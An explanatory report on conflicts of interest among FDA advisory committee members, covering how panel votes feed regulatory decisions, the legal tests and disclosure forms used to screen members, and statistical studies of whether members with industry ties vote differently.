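# Conflicts of Interest on Expert Panels Whose Judgments Trigger Regulatory Decisions

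## How an expert panel's vote becomes a regulatory decision

Government agencies often want outside help with technical questions, such as whether a new drug works or whether a device is safe enough to sell. They commonly turn to an advisory committee, a standing panel of outside experts that studies the evidence, discusses it and usually votes on an answer, while the agency makes the final decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell, relies on more than 30 of these committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress.

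The FDA has used such panels systematically since 1972. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) lists the reasons: the agency wanted to obtain specialist knowledge, to hear from groups such as consumers that were not represented within it, and to make its decisions more credible. It consults a panel mainly when the data are hard to interpret or the drug is controversial.

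Many of the people who know a disease well enough to judge a new drug for it have also received money from the drug's maker or a competitor, through consulting fees, research grants or returns on shares. Such a tie creates a conflict of interest, meaning a second interest that could interfere with the expert's duty to judge the evidence well. A conflict does not prove bias, because the expert may vote as she would have without the tie. Experts with no ties may also be biased, for reasons unrelated to money.

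### One meeting, step by step

On the morning of 30 April 2026, the FDA's Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee considered camizestrant, a breast cancer pill from AstraZeneca. The company wanted approval to sell it for patients whose tumours had developed a mutation in the ESR1 gene during their first hormone-based treatment. A blood test can detect the mutation before a scan shows the cancer growing, so the idea was to change treatment then instead of waiting for the scan.

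The agency writes the question the panel votes on. Here, the FDA asked whether the company's trial had demonstrated a "clinically meaningful benefit" in these patients, according to its *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). That is a narrower question than whether to approve the drug. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 drug panel meetings and found that the wording varied substantially even among questions about the same regulatory step, which may have influenced votes.

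A typical FDA drug committee has 11 standing members, who serve terms of up to four years. The agency can add temporary voting members with expertise in a particular meeting's topic. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the two groups separately. On 30 April, three standing members and six temporary members voted, and one of the temporary members was a patient representative. Committees normally include a consumer representative too, but the April attendance list has nobody in that role. A drug industry representative attended without a vote. Conflict-of-interest requirements do not apply to industry representatives, whose role is to speak for an interest, and in 2025 the FDA moved to remove them from committees where the law allows.

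Before a meeting, members file a form listing their financial interests and FDA staff decide who may take part. The voters also receive briefing papers from both the agency and the company. The day itself runs to a tight timetable, which the FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Agenda* (2026) gives to the minute:

| Start | Step |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | An FDA official reads the conflict-of-interest statement |
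| 8:10 | FDA opening remarks |
| 8:25 | Public hearing |
| 8:55 | AstraZeneca presents its case |
| 9:40 | FDA reviewers present theirs |
| 10:35 | Members ask clarifying questions |
| 11:00 | Members discuss the question and vote |
| 12:00 | Lunch |

Seven members of the public spoke in the morning. People who speak at these meetings are not a random sample of public opinion. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports an analysis of panel meetings from 2015 to 2023, which found that 48% of the speakers were patients or their relatives.

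After the discussion, members vote simultaneously and then explain their votes. Three members voted for camizestrant and six voted against. Those in favour stressed that the drug delayed the cancer's progression and might postpone harsher treatment such as chemotherapy. Those against said the trial had not shown longer survival or settled whether switching treatment because of a mutation is better than waiting for the disease to progress.

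On 4 September 2026, the FDA announced accelerated approval of the breast cancer drug camizestrant (brand name Etcamah) in *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to a New Breast Cancer Treatment* (2026). Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit, usually with further trials to confirm it. Free Press Journal's *AstraZeneca's Breast Cancer Drug Etcamah Gets US FDA Approval* noted that the approval came despite the panel's rejection.

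### Why regulators and companies want the same experts

Two of the five people who presented AstraZeneca's case that morning were not its employees. One was the scientific director of a precision medicine institute at Weill Cornell, and the other was the director of the breast centre at Emory University's cancer institute. In the afternoon, when the committee considered a prostate cancer drug from the same company, professors from the Mayo Clinic and Duke joined the company's side. Their credentials seem much like those the FDA would want in the committee's voting members.

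The overlap arises because companies and regulators need the same kind of expert. A company developing a cancer drug needs doctors who see many patients with that cancer, can run a trial and know what other doctors will find convincing. It pays for their time or funds research at their hospitals. A regulator judging the finished trial needs people with the same experience, and for a narrowly defined disease there may be few of them. Urfalino and Costa report that the FDA, along with much of the medical profession, believes the most competent experts are also the most likely to have worked with industry at least occasionally. The agency relies on this belief when staffing its panels, although it is not a measurement of competence.

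The FDA can have trouble recruiting the right specialists for a panel. In May 2025 its oncology committee met on four drug applications during a federal hiring freeze that kept the agency from recruiting temporary members who knew the particular cancers. An agency insider told BioSpace that the result was "absolute chaos" (*FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*).

### Advisory, presumptive and binding triggers

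How much a conflicted vote can affect a regulatory decision depends on the trigger, which is the rule or practice that links a panel's judgment to the decision. A trigger may be advisory, presumptive or binding. Under an advisory trigger, officials are free to weigh the vote alongside everything else they know. Under a presumptive trigger, they follow the panel unless they can justify doing otherwise, typically in a published explanation. Under a binding trigger, the vote determines the decision.

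The panel's vote on camizestrant was advisory, so six votes against the drug did not stop the FDA from approving it. Under a presumptive trigger, the FDA could have approved it only after answering the panel's objections, and under a binding trigger it could not have approved it at all. The stricter the trigger, the more a single vote matters to the company and the less anyone can do about a biased vote afterwards. If an FDA official suspects that one member's consulting contract decided a 5–4 advisory vote, the official can discount the result. Nobody could do that under a binding trigger, so preventing bias would depend entirely on choosing the members well.

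If an agency nearly always follows its advisers' recommendations, companies and investors will treat the panel's vote as close to decisive, whatever its legal status.

### How often the FDA follows its panels

The figures below give the share of advisory committee votes that the FDA followed, as counted in two large studies. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covered 376 voting meetings on drugs and devices from 2008 to 2015. Daval and colleagues covered prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021.

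| Votes | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: all products and safety questions, within a year | 77% | 81% |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, after one year | 85% | 88% |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, by November 2022 | 97% | 67% |

Zhang and colleagues' work is also often quoted for its finding that the FDA was stricter than its panel in 75% of disagreements. The FDA departed from 62 favourable votes and 21 unfavourable ones, according to Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019). But panels vote in favour far more often than against, so the rates of disagreement were similar, at 23% of favourable votes and 19% of unfavourable ones, as MedCity News reported in *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). Of the 21 departures from unfavourable votes, twelve were cases in which a panel wanted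 a safety measure, such as a new warning on a product already on sale, and the FDA did not adopt it within a year. Only eight were new products that the agency approved against advice.

Daval and colleagues found the reverse pattern over the longer run, with most disagreements being approvals after a negative vote. Time explains much of the difference. A drug still waiting for approval after a year counts as a disagreement if the panel voted for it and as an agreement if the panel voted against it, so a one-year cut-off makes the FDA look stricter than it is. Of the 48 new products in Zhang and colleagues' data that the FDA held back after a favourable vote, 29 later won approval. Drugs with negative votes also win approval, but more slowly. Among approved drugs in Daval and colleagues' data, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New evidence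 may have arrived during the longer wait, so the 67% in the last row may overstate how often the FDA overruled its advisers. The two studies also cover different years. Daval and colleagues' data begin in 2010, whereas almost half of the departures from favourable votes that Zhang and colleagues counted fell in 2008 and 2009, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*.

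When a panel has voted in favour of a company's new drug, the regulator has nearly always approved it, usually within months. After an unfavourable vote, the regulator has refused approval at first, and the drug has often faced a long delay.

None of this proves that the votes influenced the decisions. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the agreement, which agreement rates alone cannot distinguish: the panels persuade the FDA, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA organises the panel to get the answer it wants. A biased vote does real damage in the first case and much less in the second. In the third, the bias enters through the choice of members.

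Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from its panels' advice more often when the members were divided. In 2019, for instance, it approved the myeloma drug selinexor after its oncology panel had voted 8–5 to wait for more data. This tendency offers some protection against conflicts of interest, since one member's vote is most likely to decide the result when the panel is split, which is also when the FDA is most likely to set the result aside.

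The best-known override came in June 2021, when the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab (brand name Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although 10 of the 11 panel members had voted against it. Three members of the committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor and co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues, called it possibly the worst FDA approval in his memory, a remark quoted in the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The decision caused an uproar partly because such overrides are rare. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a count of only six approvals after negative votes in 133 meetings between 2017 and 2022. An agency loses public trust when it overrides its advisers, so their votes carry some force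 even though they are not legally binding.

It is less clear whether the FDA is still as reluctant to overrule its panels. According to a count by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by BioSpace, the agency went against its panels in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. Two of the three were approvals after negative votes. The FDA then held no panels on individual drugs for nine months, until the April 2026 session on camizestrant (BioSpace, *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*). More votes followed in July, and in September the FDA announced a nationwide search for new members (2026). Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, but the agreement rates from 2008 to 2021 may overstate how much protection a negative vote now gives.

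### Measuring whether ties go with votes

No one can tell from a single vote whether a financial tie influenced it. If a member who had once consulted for AstraZeneca had voted yes on camizestrant, that member might have been persuaded by the same clinical reasons the other members in favour gave, or influenced by the money. Researchers therefore compare many votes by members with and without ties, and they report the difference in one of two ways.

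In an invented record of 200 votes, members with ties cast 100, 60 of them for the company, and members without ties cast the other 100, 50 of them for the company. The relative risk is the ratio of the two proportions, 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, so tied members were 20% more likely to vote for the company. The odds ratio is the ratio of the two groups' odds (votes for divided by votes against), (60/40) / (50/50) = 1.5. Both measures equal 1 when the groups vote for the company at the same rate. When favourable votes are common, as they are on FDA panels, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the relative risk, so reading an odds ratio of 1.5 as "50% more likely" overstates the effect.

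A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the relative risk of 1.2, the interval runs from about 0.93 to 1.55. Because that range includes 1, these 200 votes are compatible with ties making no difference, but also with a sizeable effect. With 2,000 votes in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 1.11 to 1.30, and chance would no longer be a good explanation. The calculation assumes that votes are independent. Members at the same meeting hear the same evidence about the same drug, so their votes tend to move together, and an interval that doesn't account for this will usually be too narrow.

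## Deciding which interests count as a conflict

Comparing the votes of members with and without ties requires first defining a tie. The FDA's ethics staff have to decide which kinds of interest matter, whose interests, in which companies, above what size and over what period.

Interests differ in how a vote could affect the member's income. Shares may rise or fall as soon as investors hear the result. A patent on the product earns royalties only if the product sells. The vote can't change a consulting fee that the company has already paid, but the member may hope for another contract. Research grants usually go to a university, yet a researcher's staff, publications and promotion can depend on them. An employee of the company depends on it for a whole salary.

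Which company the money comes from also matters. A tie to the sponsor gives a member a reason to vote for the product, while a tie to a competitor usually gives her a reason to vote against it, since the product could take some of the competitor's sales.

Organisations use different criteria to decide which interests count as a conflict. Boyd and Bero (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, reviewed the options for the World Health Organization. Two American research funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, required scientists to disclose $10,000 in annual income from a related company or 5% of its shares. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence also asked about private medical practice that a decision could affect, because a surgeon can profit from a new procedure without taking any company's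 money. Boyd and Bero found no empirical evidence that explicit criteria work better than case-by-case decisions, although criteria may make the decisions easier. The $10,000 threshold is therefore a convention, since nobody had shown that income begins to affect judgment at that amount.

### Two legal tests

US law applies two tests to a panel member's interests. The stricter one, section 208 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 208), bars a member from taking part in a matter that will have a "direct and predictable effect" on her financial interests. It covers most FDA panel members because the agency appoints them as "special government employees", who work for the government temporarily. FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations* (2016), a guidance document that was still a draft ten years later, defines an effect as direct if there is a close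 causal link between the decision and the interest, and as predictable if there is a real, rather than speculative, possibility that it will occur.

The broader test is in a regulation, the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), usually known as section 502 (5 C.F.R. 2635.502). Under this test, an appearance issue exists if a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the member's impartiality.

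| | Section 208: financial conflict | Section 502: appearance issue |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests | The member, her spouse, minor children, business partners and employer, organisations she helps to run, and any employer she is negotiating with | Also other people in her household, close relatives, and organisations in which she is active |
| Which companies | Any company the decision would affect, including close competitors | Mainly the sponsor and other parties to the matter |
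| What period | Current interests and those under negotiation | Also the past 12 months, and sometimes longer |
| Link to the meeting | The decision would directly and predictably affect the interest | A relationship with a party can be enough, even if it has nothing to do with the product |
| Result | She stays out unless an exemption or waiver applies | She stays out if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality, unless the FDA authorises her to take part |

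The table includes competitors because FDA's *Financial Conflicts of Interest Overview*, a set of slides for committee members, gives the makers of closely competing drugs as an example of affected organisations. The slides also mention exemptions for interests too remote or too small to affect a member's work.

Consulting contracts show how the two tests work together. A member who is advising the sponsor on the drug under review probably has a disqualifying interest under section 208. If the contract concerns another drug, the FDA may decide that the panel's work will not affect the contract, but the relationship still raises an appearance issue. A contract that ended four months ago is covered only by section 502. After a year, the FDA normally stops counting the contract, unless the relationship was long and valuable or involved the product itself.

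Past work for a competitor may not count as a conflict under either test. If a member's contract with a rival company ended a month before the meeting, section 208 does not apply, because the interest is no longer current. Section 502 covers the past year's clients only if they are parties to the matter, and the FDA generally takes "parties" to mean the sponsor. Section 502 also has a catch-all clause for any other circumstances that might raise doubts. That clause could cover the contract, but only if the member or an official thinks to invoke it.

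### What members have to report

Members report their interests on Form FDA 3410. The agency sends a list of relevant products, companies and issues with the form, and members must report their interests in the listed companies even when those interests have nothing to do with the product. FDA's *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report for Special Government Employees* (2001), an early edition of the form, has separate entries for:

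- investments, with their current value and whether they make up less than 5%, 5–15% or more than 15% of the member's net worth
- employment and consulting, including work under negotiation
- contracts and research grants, with the member's role and the amounts that go to her and to her institution
- patents, royalties and trademarks
- paid work as an expert witness, speaker or writer in the past 12 months
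- past financial involvement with the meeting's subject, with no limit on how far back to go
- "other involvements" that might give the appearance of a conflict

The periods were the same when GAO examined the form for its 2026 audit. Members also file a general government form, the OGE 450, whether or not their committee met that year, according to FDA's *Special Government Employees (SGEs) Resources*. The OGE 450 covers the previous 12 months, but members list only the sources of their income, not the amounts, according to FDA's *Instructions for Completing Form OGE 450* (2026).

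The screen can identify only the interests that members know about and choose to report. According to the 2001 edition of Form 3410, university employees had no duty to ask their employer about grants in which they were not involved. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on members' disclosures and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

### Ties through patient and consumer groups

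Patient and consumer representatives seldom have consulting contracts or research grants from drug companies. But many help run charities and advocacy groups, and drug companies fund many of those groups. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked for such connections at 234 voting meetings of FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022.

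The researchers took the representatives' names and declared affiliations from meeting records, then searched online for other affiliations. An affiliation counted if the representative led the organisation or was repeatedly active in it during the year of the meeting. They then searched the organisations' websites and annual reports for drug company donations in the same year.

At 38.0% of the meetings (about 89), at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an organisation that drug companies funded. At 10.7% (about 25), the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Some committees had much higher rates. Consumer representatives with ties to company-funded groups attended 88.9% of the nervous system drugs committee's meetings.

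These figures are probably too low, since Kanter and Mankowitz counted an organisation as having no drug company donors when they could not find a donor list. They did not test whether the ties affected votes. A donation may also be a small part of an organisation's budget, although an earlier survey they cite found that 12% of patient organisations got more than half their money from industry.

A definition of conflict limited to money that the member or her family receives would miss all of these ties. Section 502 is broad enough to cover many of the ties to sponsors. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a member may have an appearance issue if she is an officer of a nonprofit that the sponsor has funded in the past year, even if the money had nothing to do with the product. But she has to report the tie first, and the natural place is the "other involvements" part of Form 3410, which Kanter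 and Mankowitz estimate takes up about 2% of the form. Its examples, such as gifts of research materials, suit scientists better than charity directors. Boyd and Bero had warned twenty years earlier that such open-ended questions were likely to produce uninformative answers.

The FDA may have known about many of these ties and authorised the members to take part. Outsiders can't tell, because the agency does not publish its appearance authorisations.

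### Payments after the vote

The forms also don't cover money received after the meeting. In July 2010 a panel voted 7–1 for ticagrelor (Brilinta), AstraZeneca's drug for preventing blood clots, and the FDA announced no conflicts among the voters. The four physicians who voted all received money or research support later from AstraZeneca or from companies with similar drugs. Charles Piller reported the case in *Hidden Conflicts?*, a 2018 investigation for Science.

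Piller studied 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs it approved between 2008 and 2014. He checked their records for 2013 to 2016 in Open Payments, a federal database of what companies pay doctors. Forty of the 107 had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or their competitors. Of those, 26 had received more than $100,000 and seven more than $1 million.

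These sums do not show that companies were rewarding panel members for their votes, because companies hire leading specialists whether or not they have served on a panel. One of the four ticagrelor physicians, the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, told Science that the expectation of money had not influenced his vote, and that nearly $2 million of research funding recorded under his name had gone to Duke University. The totals also include payments from competitors, which had little reason to reward anyone for approving a rival's drug. A better test would compare the later income of members who voted for and against the same product.

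Future payments are a concern even without a deal, though. A specialist who knows that companies often hire people like her may prefer not to offend one. Halperin himself agreed that expected rewards could bias people.

The law requires panel members to declare a prospective employer and any consulting work under negotiation, but not payments that they merely expect. The FDA's disclosure rule for doctors who run clinical trials also covers payments of $25,000 or more, apart from research costs, that the sponsoring company makes up to a year after the study ends. Under a similar rule for panel members, such payments would be disclosed after the vote, too late to keep anyone off the panel, but members could promise in advance to refuse them for a year or two. According to Halperin, some medical organisations already ask this of the people who write their treatment guidelines.

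Piller also found earlier payments that the FDA had not mentioned publicly. He checked journal articles by the 17 physicians who received the most money after their votes. Around the time of their panel service, 11 had acknowledged support from competitors, and five of those had also acknowledged support from a maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had issued no conflict waivers for them. The members may have failed to report the money, or the FDA may have judged that it did not matter.

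One of Piller's examples shows how hard that judgment can be. In 2016 a Harvard rheumatologist chaired the panel on Amjevita, Amgen's version of AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira. In the preceding months, Amgen, the sponsor, had supplied drugs worth $232,000 for his research, and AbbVie, its main competitor, had supplied $819,000 worth. He said he had told the FDA about the donations, which were for a publicly funded study, and did not consider them a conflict.

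### How large the stake is

The FDA no longer publishes how it decides whether an interest is large enough to matter. Guidance from 2008 set out a ten-step procedure, and the agency would not grant a waiver if a member's conflicting interests totaled more than $50,000. GAO found that the agency withdrew that guidance in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, tried to use share prices to measure panel members' financial stake in a vote. They reasoned that if a panel's vote barely moves a company's shares, members who own those shares have little to gain from voting one way or the other. The FDA gave Vernon financial support for the work.

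They studied 24 meetings from 2006 using a method called an event study. For each company, they first estimated how its shares normally moved with the stock market. They then calculated the abnormal return, which is the part of a day's return that the market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Adding up the effect over several days around the vote gives the total movement the meeting might have caused.

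For the fourteen meetings on general topics, share prices moved by an average of −0.09% over three days, which is no detectable effect. The other ten meetings concerned particular products from 12 companies, whose shares fell by an average of 2.48% over three days and 11.15% over eleven. Both falls were statistically significant. Golec and Vernon concluded that panel meetings rarely move share prices and that the effects are usually small.

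The price changes varied widely around the averages. One company's shares fell by 38% in the three days around its meeting, which the paper describes as unusual. The other eleven rose by about 0.8% on average. The typical movement was therefore small, but a member with $50,000 in the company whose shares fell by 38% would have lost about $19,000.

A bigger difficulty is that share prices react only to surprises. Suppose a share will be worth $20 if the panel votes yes and $10 if it votes no, and investors think a yes vote is 90% likely. The share will trade at about $19 before the meeting. A yes vote then raises it by $1, or about 5%, and an event study records a small effect. But for a member who could swing the vote, the difference between the outcomes is $10 a share. Golec and Vernon acknowledge that investors' expectations can hide gains this way.

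The study is even less informative about consulting income and future work. It uses share prices as a guide to the indirect benefits that members with other ties might receive, but a consultant's fees depend on whether someone at the company wants to hire her again, not on the share price. A large company's shares may hardly react to one drug, while the team that sells the drug cares a great deal about the result and has its own budget for advisers. The sums also differ. A fall of 2.48% would cost the owner of $50,000 in shares about $1,240, whereas a quarter of the physicians in Piller's investigation later received more than $100,000 in payments or research support. Nobody has shown that this money depended on their votes, but an analysis of share prices could not detect such a link if it existed.

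### Careers, published views and ideology

A researcher who has defended a theory for twenty years may find it as hard to vote against that theory as a consultant would to vote against a client. Boyd and Bero count professional advancement among the competing interests that matter, although they consider money the most likely to damage public trust.

The FDA's draft guidance treats some non-financial interests as possible appearance issues, including a close friendship with an officer of the sponsor, past involvement in a lawsuit about the product, and having been a patient in one of its trials. A member who helped research the product may also have to stay out, on the principle that nobody should review her own work. When a member sits on the board of a charity that the sponsor funds, the FDA also considers whether the charity has taken a position on the product.

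The agency has gone further in practice, according to *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and seven other organisations. They objected that FDA staff routinely excluded members for "intellectual bias", a phrase that does not appear in the draft.

There are good reasons not to exclude people from a panel for their opinions. Someone who has studied a drug closely will usually have formed an opinion of it, and a published warning about its side effects may be the reason to want her on the panel. Removing everyone with an opinion would leave the people who know least. Opinions are also harder to screen than money. A member can report how many shares she owns and sell them before the meeting, but there is no comparable way to measure how firmly she holds a view or to remove it. An official who may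 exclude people for their views could also use that power to keep out those likely to vote against the decision the official wants.

Officials can shape a panel's views by choosing whom to invite, even without a rule that excludes anyone. In 2025 the FDA held five meetings of ad hoc "expert panels", which are not subject to the law on advisory committees. Many of the participants had contrarian views and financial interests in the subject, according to *FDA's New Expert Panels Are Rife With Financial Conflicts And Fringe Views*, a news story republished by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

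It is sensible to treat a personal stake in the answer as a conflict, but not an opinion about it. A member who ran the trial under review, or who testified in a lawsuit over the product, has done something specific that a screener can verify and that few other experts will have done. General beliefs about drug prices, regulation or the pharmaceutical industry do not meet that standard. Where such beliefs matter, a regulator can appoint members who disagree with one another.

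### The January 2025 case

In January 2025 the FDA's committee on anaesthetic and pain-relief drugs considered an injection for leg pain caused by a herniated disc in the lower back. GAO reports that one member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms.

Asking only about interests in the sponsor would have missed the member's shares in two competing firms. Section 208 covers competitors as well, and the member held the shares at the time, so there was no need to examine past interests. The remaining question was whether the meeting could have a direct and predictable effect on the shares. A successful new treatment could take sales from the two firms, and the FDA treated the holding as a conflict. It then granted a waiver, partly because the two investments together came to less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

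That percentage implies that if the shares were worth $25,000 in total, the member had more than $500,000 in such investments, and if they were worth $50,000, more than $1 million. If a vote for the injection had cut the price of both companies' shares by 10%, the member would have lost between $2,500 and $5,000, or less than 0.5% of those investments. Golec and Vernon tracked one company for each product and apparently left out competitors, so their results are little help in judging whether 10% is realistic. The prospect of a loss of any size gave the member a reason to vote against the sponsor.

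The answer would have been less clear if the member had instead earned $50,000 by advising the two firms, under contracts that ended a month before the meeting. Section 208 would not have applied, and section 502 would have applied only through its catch-all clause. Yet the fees would have been at least ten times what the member would have lost on the shares, and the two firms might have offered more work later.

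## Testing whether tied members vote differently from colleagues at the same meeting

The simplest way to compare members with and without ties is to add up their votes from many meetings, but this can give the wrong answer because some drugs deserve more favorable votes than others.

Suppose that at one meeting, 6 of 8 tied members and 3 of 4 others vote for a good drug. At another meeting, 1 of 4 tied members and 2 of 8 others vote for a poor drug. Ties make no difference at either meeting, since both groups vote yes at the same rate, 75% at the first and 25% at the second. But in total, 7 of 12 tied members vote yes, compared with 5 of 12 others, a relative risk of 1.4. The apparent effect arises only because more tied members sit on the panel that reviews the better drug.

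Vote totals pooled across FDA committees could easily mislead, because ties are much more common on some committees than on others. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined the agency's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Members of the anaesthetic drugs committee had a disclosed tie at 51% of their attendances, compared with 10% for the reproductive health committee. If one of those committees also reviewed better drugs, its members would have reason to vote for approval more often, whether or not they had ties. Comparing members only with colleagues at the same meeting avoids this problem.

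A comparison within meetings can use only votes that were not unanimous, from panels that included both tied and untied members. A unanimous vote can't show which group favored the drug more, and a meeting where everyone or no one had a tie has no comparison group.

### Combining the meetings

One panel is too small to reveal much, so researchers need a way to combine many meetings without mixing their votes together. Mantel and Haenszel (1959) worked out such a method for studies of disease, in which patients of different ages, for example, need separate comparisons. For panel votes, each meeting gets its own comparison. StatsDirect's *Relative Risk (Risk Ratio) Meta-analysis* gives the formula for a combined relative risk, which looks like this for panel votes:

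relative risk = Σ(a × U / N) ÷ Σ(b × T / N)

For each meeting, a is the number of tied members who voted yes and b is the number of other members who voted yes. T is the number of tied members, U is the number of others, and N is the total number who voted. Σ means the sum over all meetings. With only one meeting, the formula gives the ordinary relative risk.

Here it is for two invented meetings of twelve voters each:

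| Meeting | Tied members voting yes | Others voting yes | Relative risk | a × U / N | b × T / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 1.50 | 3 × 8 / 12 = 2.00 | 4 × 4 / 12 = 1.33 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 3 of 10 | 1.67 | 1 × 10 / 12 = 0.83 | 3 × 2 / 12 = 0.50 |
| Both | | | 1.55 | 2.83 | 1.83 |

The combined relative risk is 2.83 / 1.83, or about 1.55, so tied members were about 55% more likely to vote yes than colleagues at the same meeting. Adding up the votes across meetings first would give 4 of 6 tied members against 7 of 18 untied members, a relative risk of 1.71. That figure is too high because more of the tied members were at meeting A, where the drug was more popular with everyone.

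With so few votes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The usual 95% confidence interval for these figures runs from about 0.70 to 3.43.

A relative risk calculated without unanimous meetings describes how tied members and their colleagues differ when a panel is divided. The average difference across all of a panel's votes is smaller. For example, if a third panel of four tied members and eight others had all voted yes, including it would have added 2.67 to both totals and reduced the relative risk to 1.22. A unanimous rejection would have added nothing to either total.

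### Simulating the votes

Another way to analyse the same votes is a Monte Carlo test, which uses random numbers to simulate what would happen if ties made no difference. At meeting A, half of the members without ties voted yes, so the simulation gives each of the four tied members a 50% chance of voting yes. At meeting B, the corresponding chance is 30% for each of the two tied members. The expected number of yes votes from tied members is therefore:

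4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6

The tied members actually cast four yes votes. To find out whether that is surprising, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each tied member, counts a yes if the number is below 0.5 at meeting A or below 0.3 at meeting B, and adds up the yes votes. For these invented meetings, about 22% of such trials would produce four or more yes votes, so four is not surprising. Lurie and colleagues repeated this process 100,000 times with the real FDA votes.

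The simulation treats the voting rate among members without ties as if it were known exactly. At meeting A that rate comes from eight people, so one changed vote would have moved it from 50% to 38% or 63%. The confidence interval for the Mantel-Haenszel relative risk allows for chance in both groups, but the simulation allows for it only among tied members. The simulation will therefore tend to produce a significant result too easily.

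### Votes from 2001 to 2004

Lurie and colleagues applied both methods to the FDA's drug committees. Four of the five researchers worked for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had threatened in 2001 to sue the agency for not disclosing enough about members' interests. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* described the researchers as leading FDA critics.

The researchers collected records of 221 meetings and took members' ties from the conflict-of-interest statement that opens each meeting. Of these meetings, 110 concerned specific products, and 76 of those included a usable yes-or-no vote. If a panel had voted on several questions, the researchers chose one, giving priority to questions about approving or withdrawing the drug and choosing at random between questions of equal priority. The person who entered the votes in the database could not see which members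 had ties. These precautions made it harder for the researchers' own views to affect the results.

Thirty-four of the 76 votes were unanimous, and many of the remaining meetings had no members with the relevant kind of tie. That left few meetings for the comparison of individual votes:

| Members' ties | Meetings | Relative risk of voting for the drug | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39–1.39 |
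| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12–1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03–1.17 |

The sponsor result is too imprecise to be much use. Its interval is compatible with tied members being either far less or considerably more likely than their colleagues to support the drug.

Unexpectedly, members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the sponsor's drug, a significant difference. They cast 36 yes votes, above the Monte Carlo simulation's prediction of 29.5 and its 95% range of 23.5 to 34.5. The lead researcher, Peter Lurie, told a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, that the finding was somewhat paradoxical (Lurie (2007), *Presentation to the IOM Committee on Conflict of Interest in Medical Research*).

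The study's discussion misinterprets the relative risk of 1.10 for ties to either company as a "10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favor the index drug" (the drug under review) for each tied member. A press release from Public Citizen (2006) repeated this claim, as did FDAnews' *Study Blasts FDA Advisory Committees Regarding Conflicts of Interest*. The relative risk compares the votes of individuals, not the outcomes of meetings. On a panel of twelve with three tied members, raising those three members' chance of voting yes from 50% to 55% would increase the expected number of yes votes from 6 to 6.15. That could change the result only if the vote was very close, and removing the tied members would not have reversed the majority at any meeting in the study.

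### The FDA's larger study

The FDA then paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the analysis with more meetings. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) reported the results in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*. Public Citizen shared its data with the firm and answered questions about its methods, so both sides of the argument contributed to the study.

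The firm used 74 of the original 76 votes and added 98 more, for a total of 172. The new votes extended to March 2008 and included panels on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines. Some official statements, mainly from 2001, had mentioned a member's waiver but not whether the interest was in the sponsor or a competitor. The FDA supplied this information for 131 waivers.

| Members' ties | Relative risk (95% interval) | Expected yes votes (95% range) | Actual yes votes |
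|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) | 34.1 (27.5–40.6) | 29 |
| To a competitor | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) | 82.5 (72.1–92.9) | 95 |
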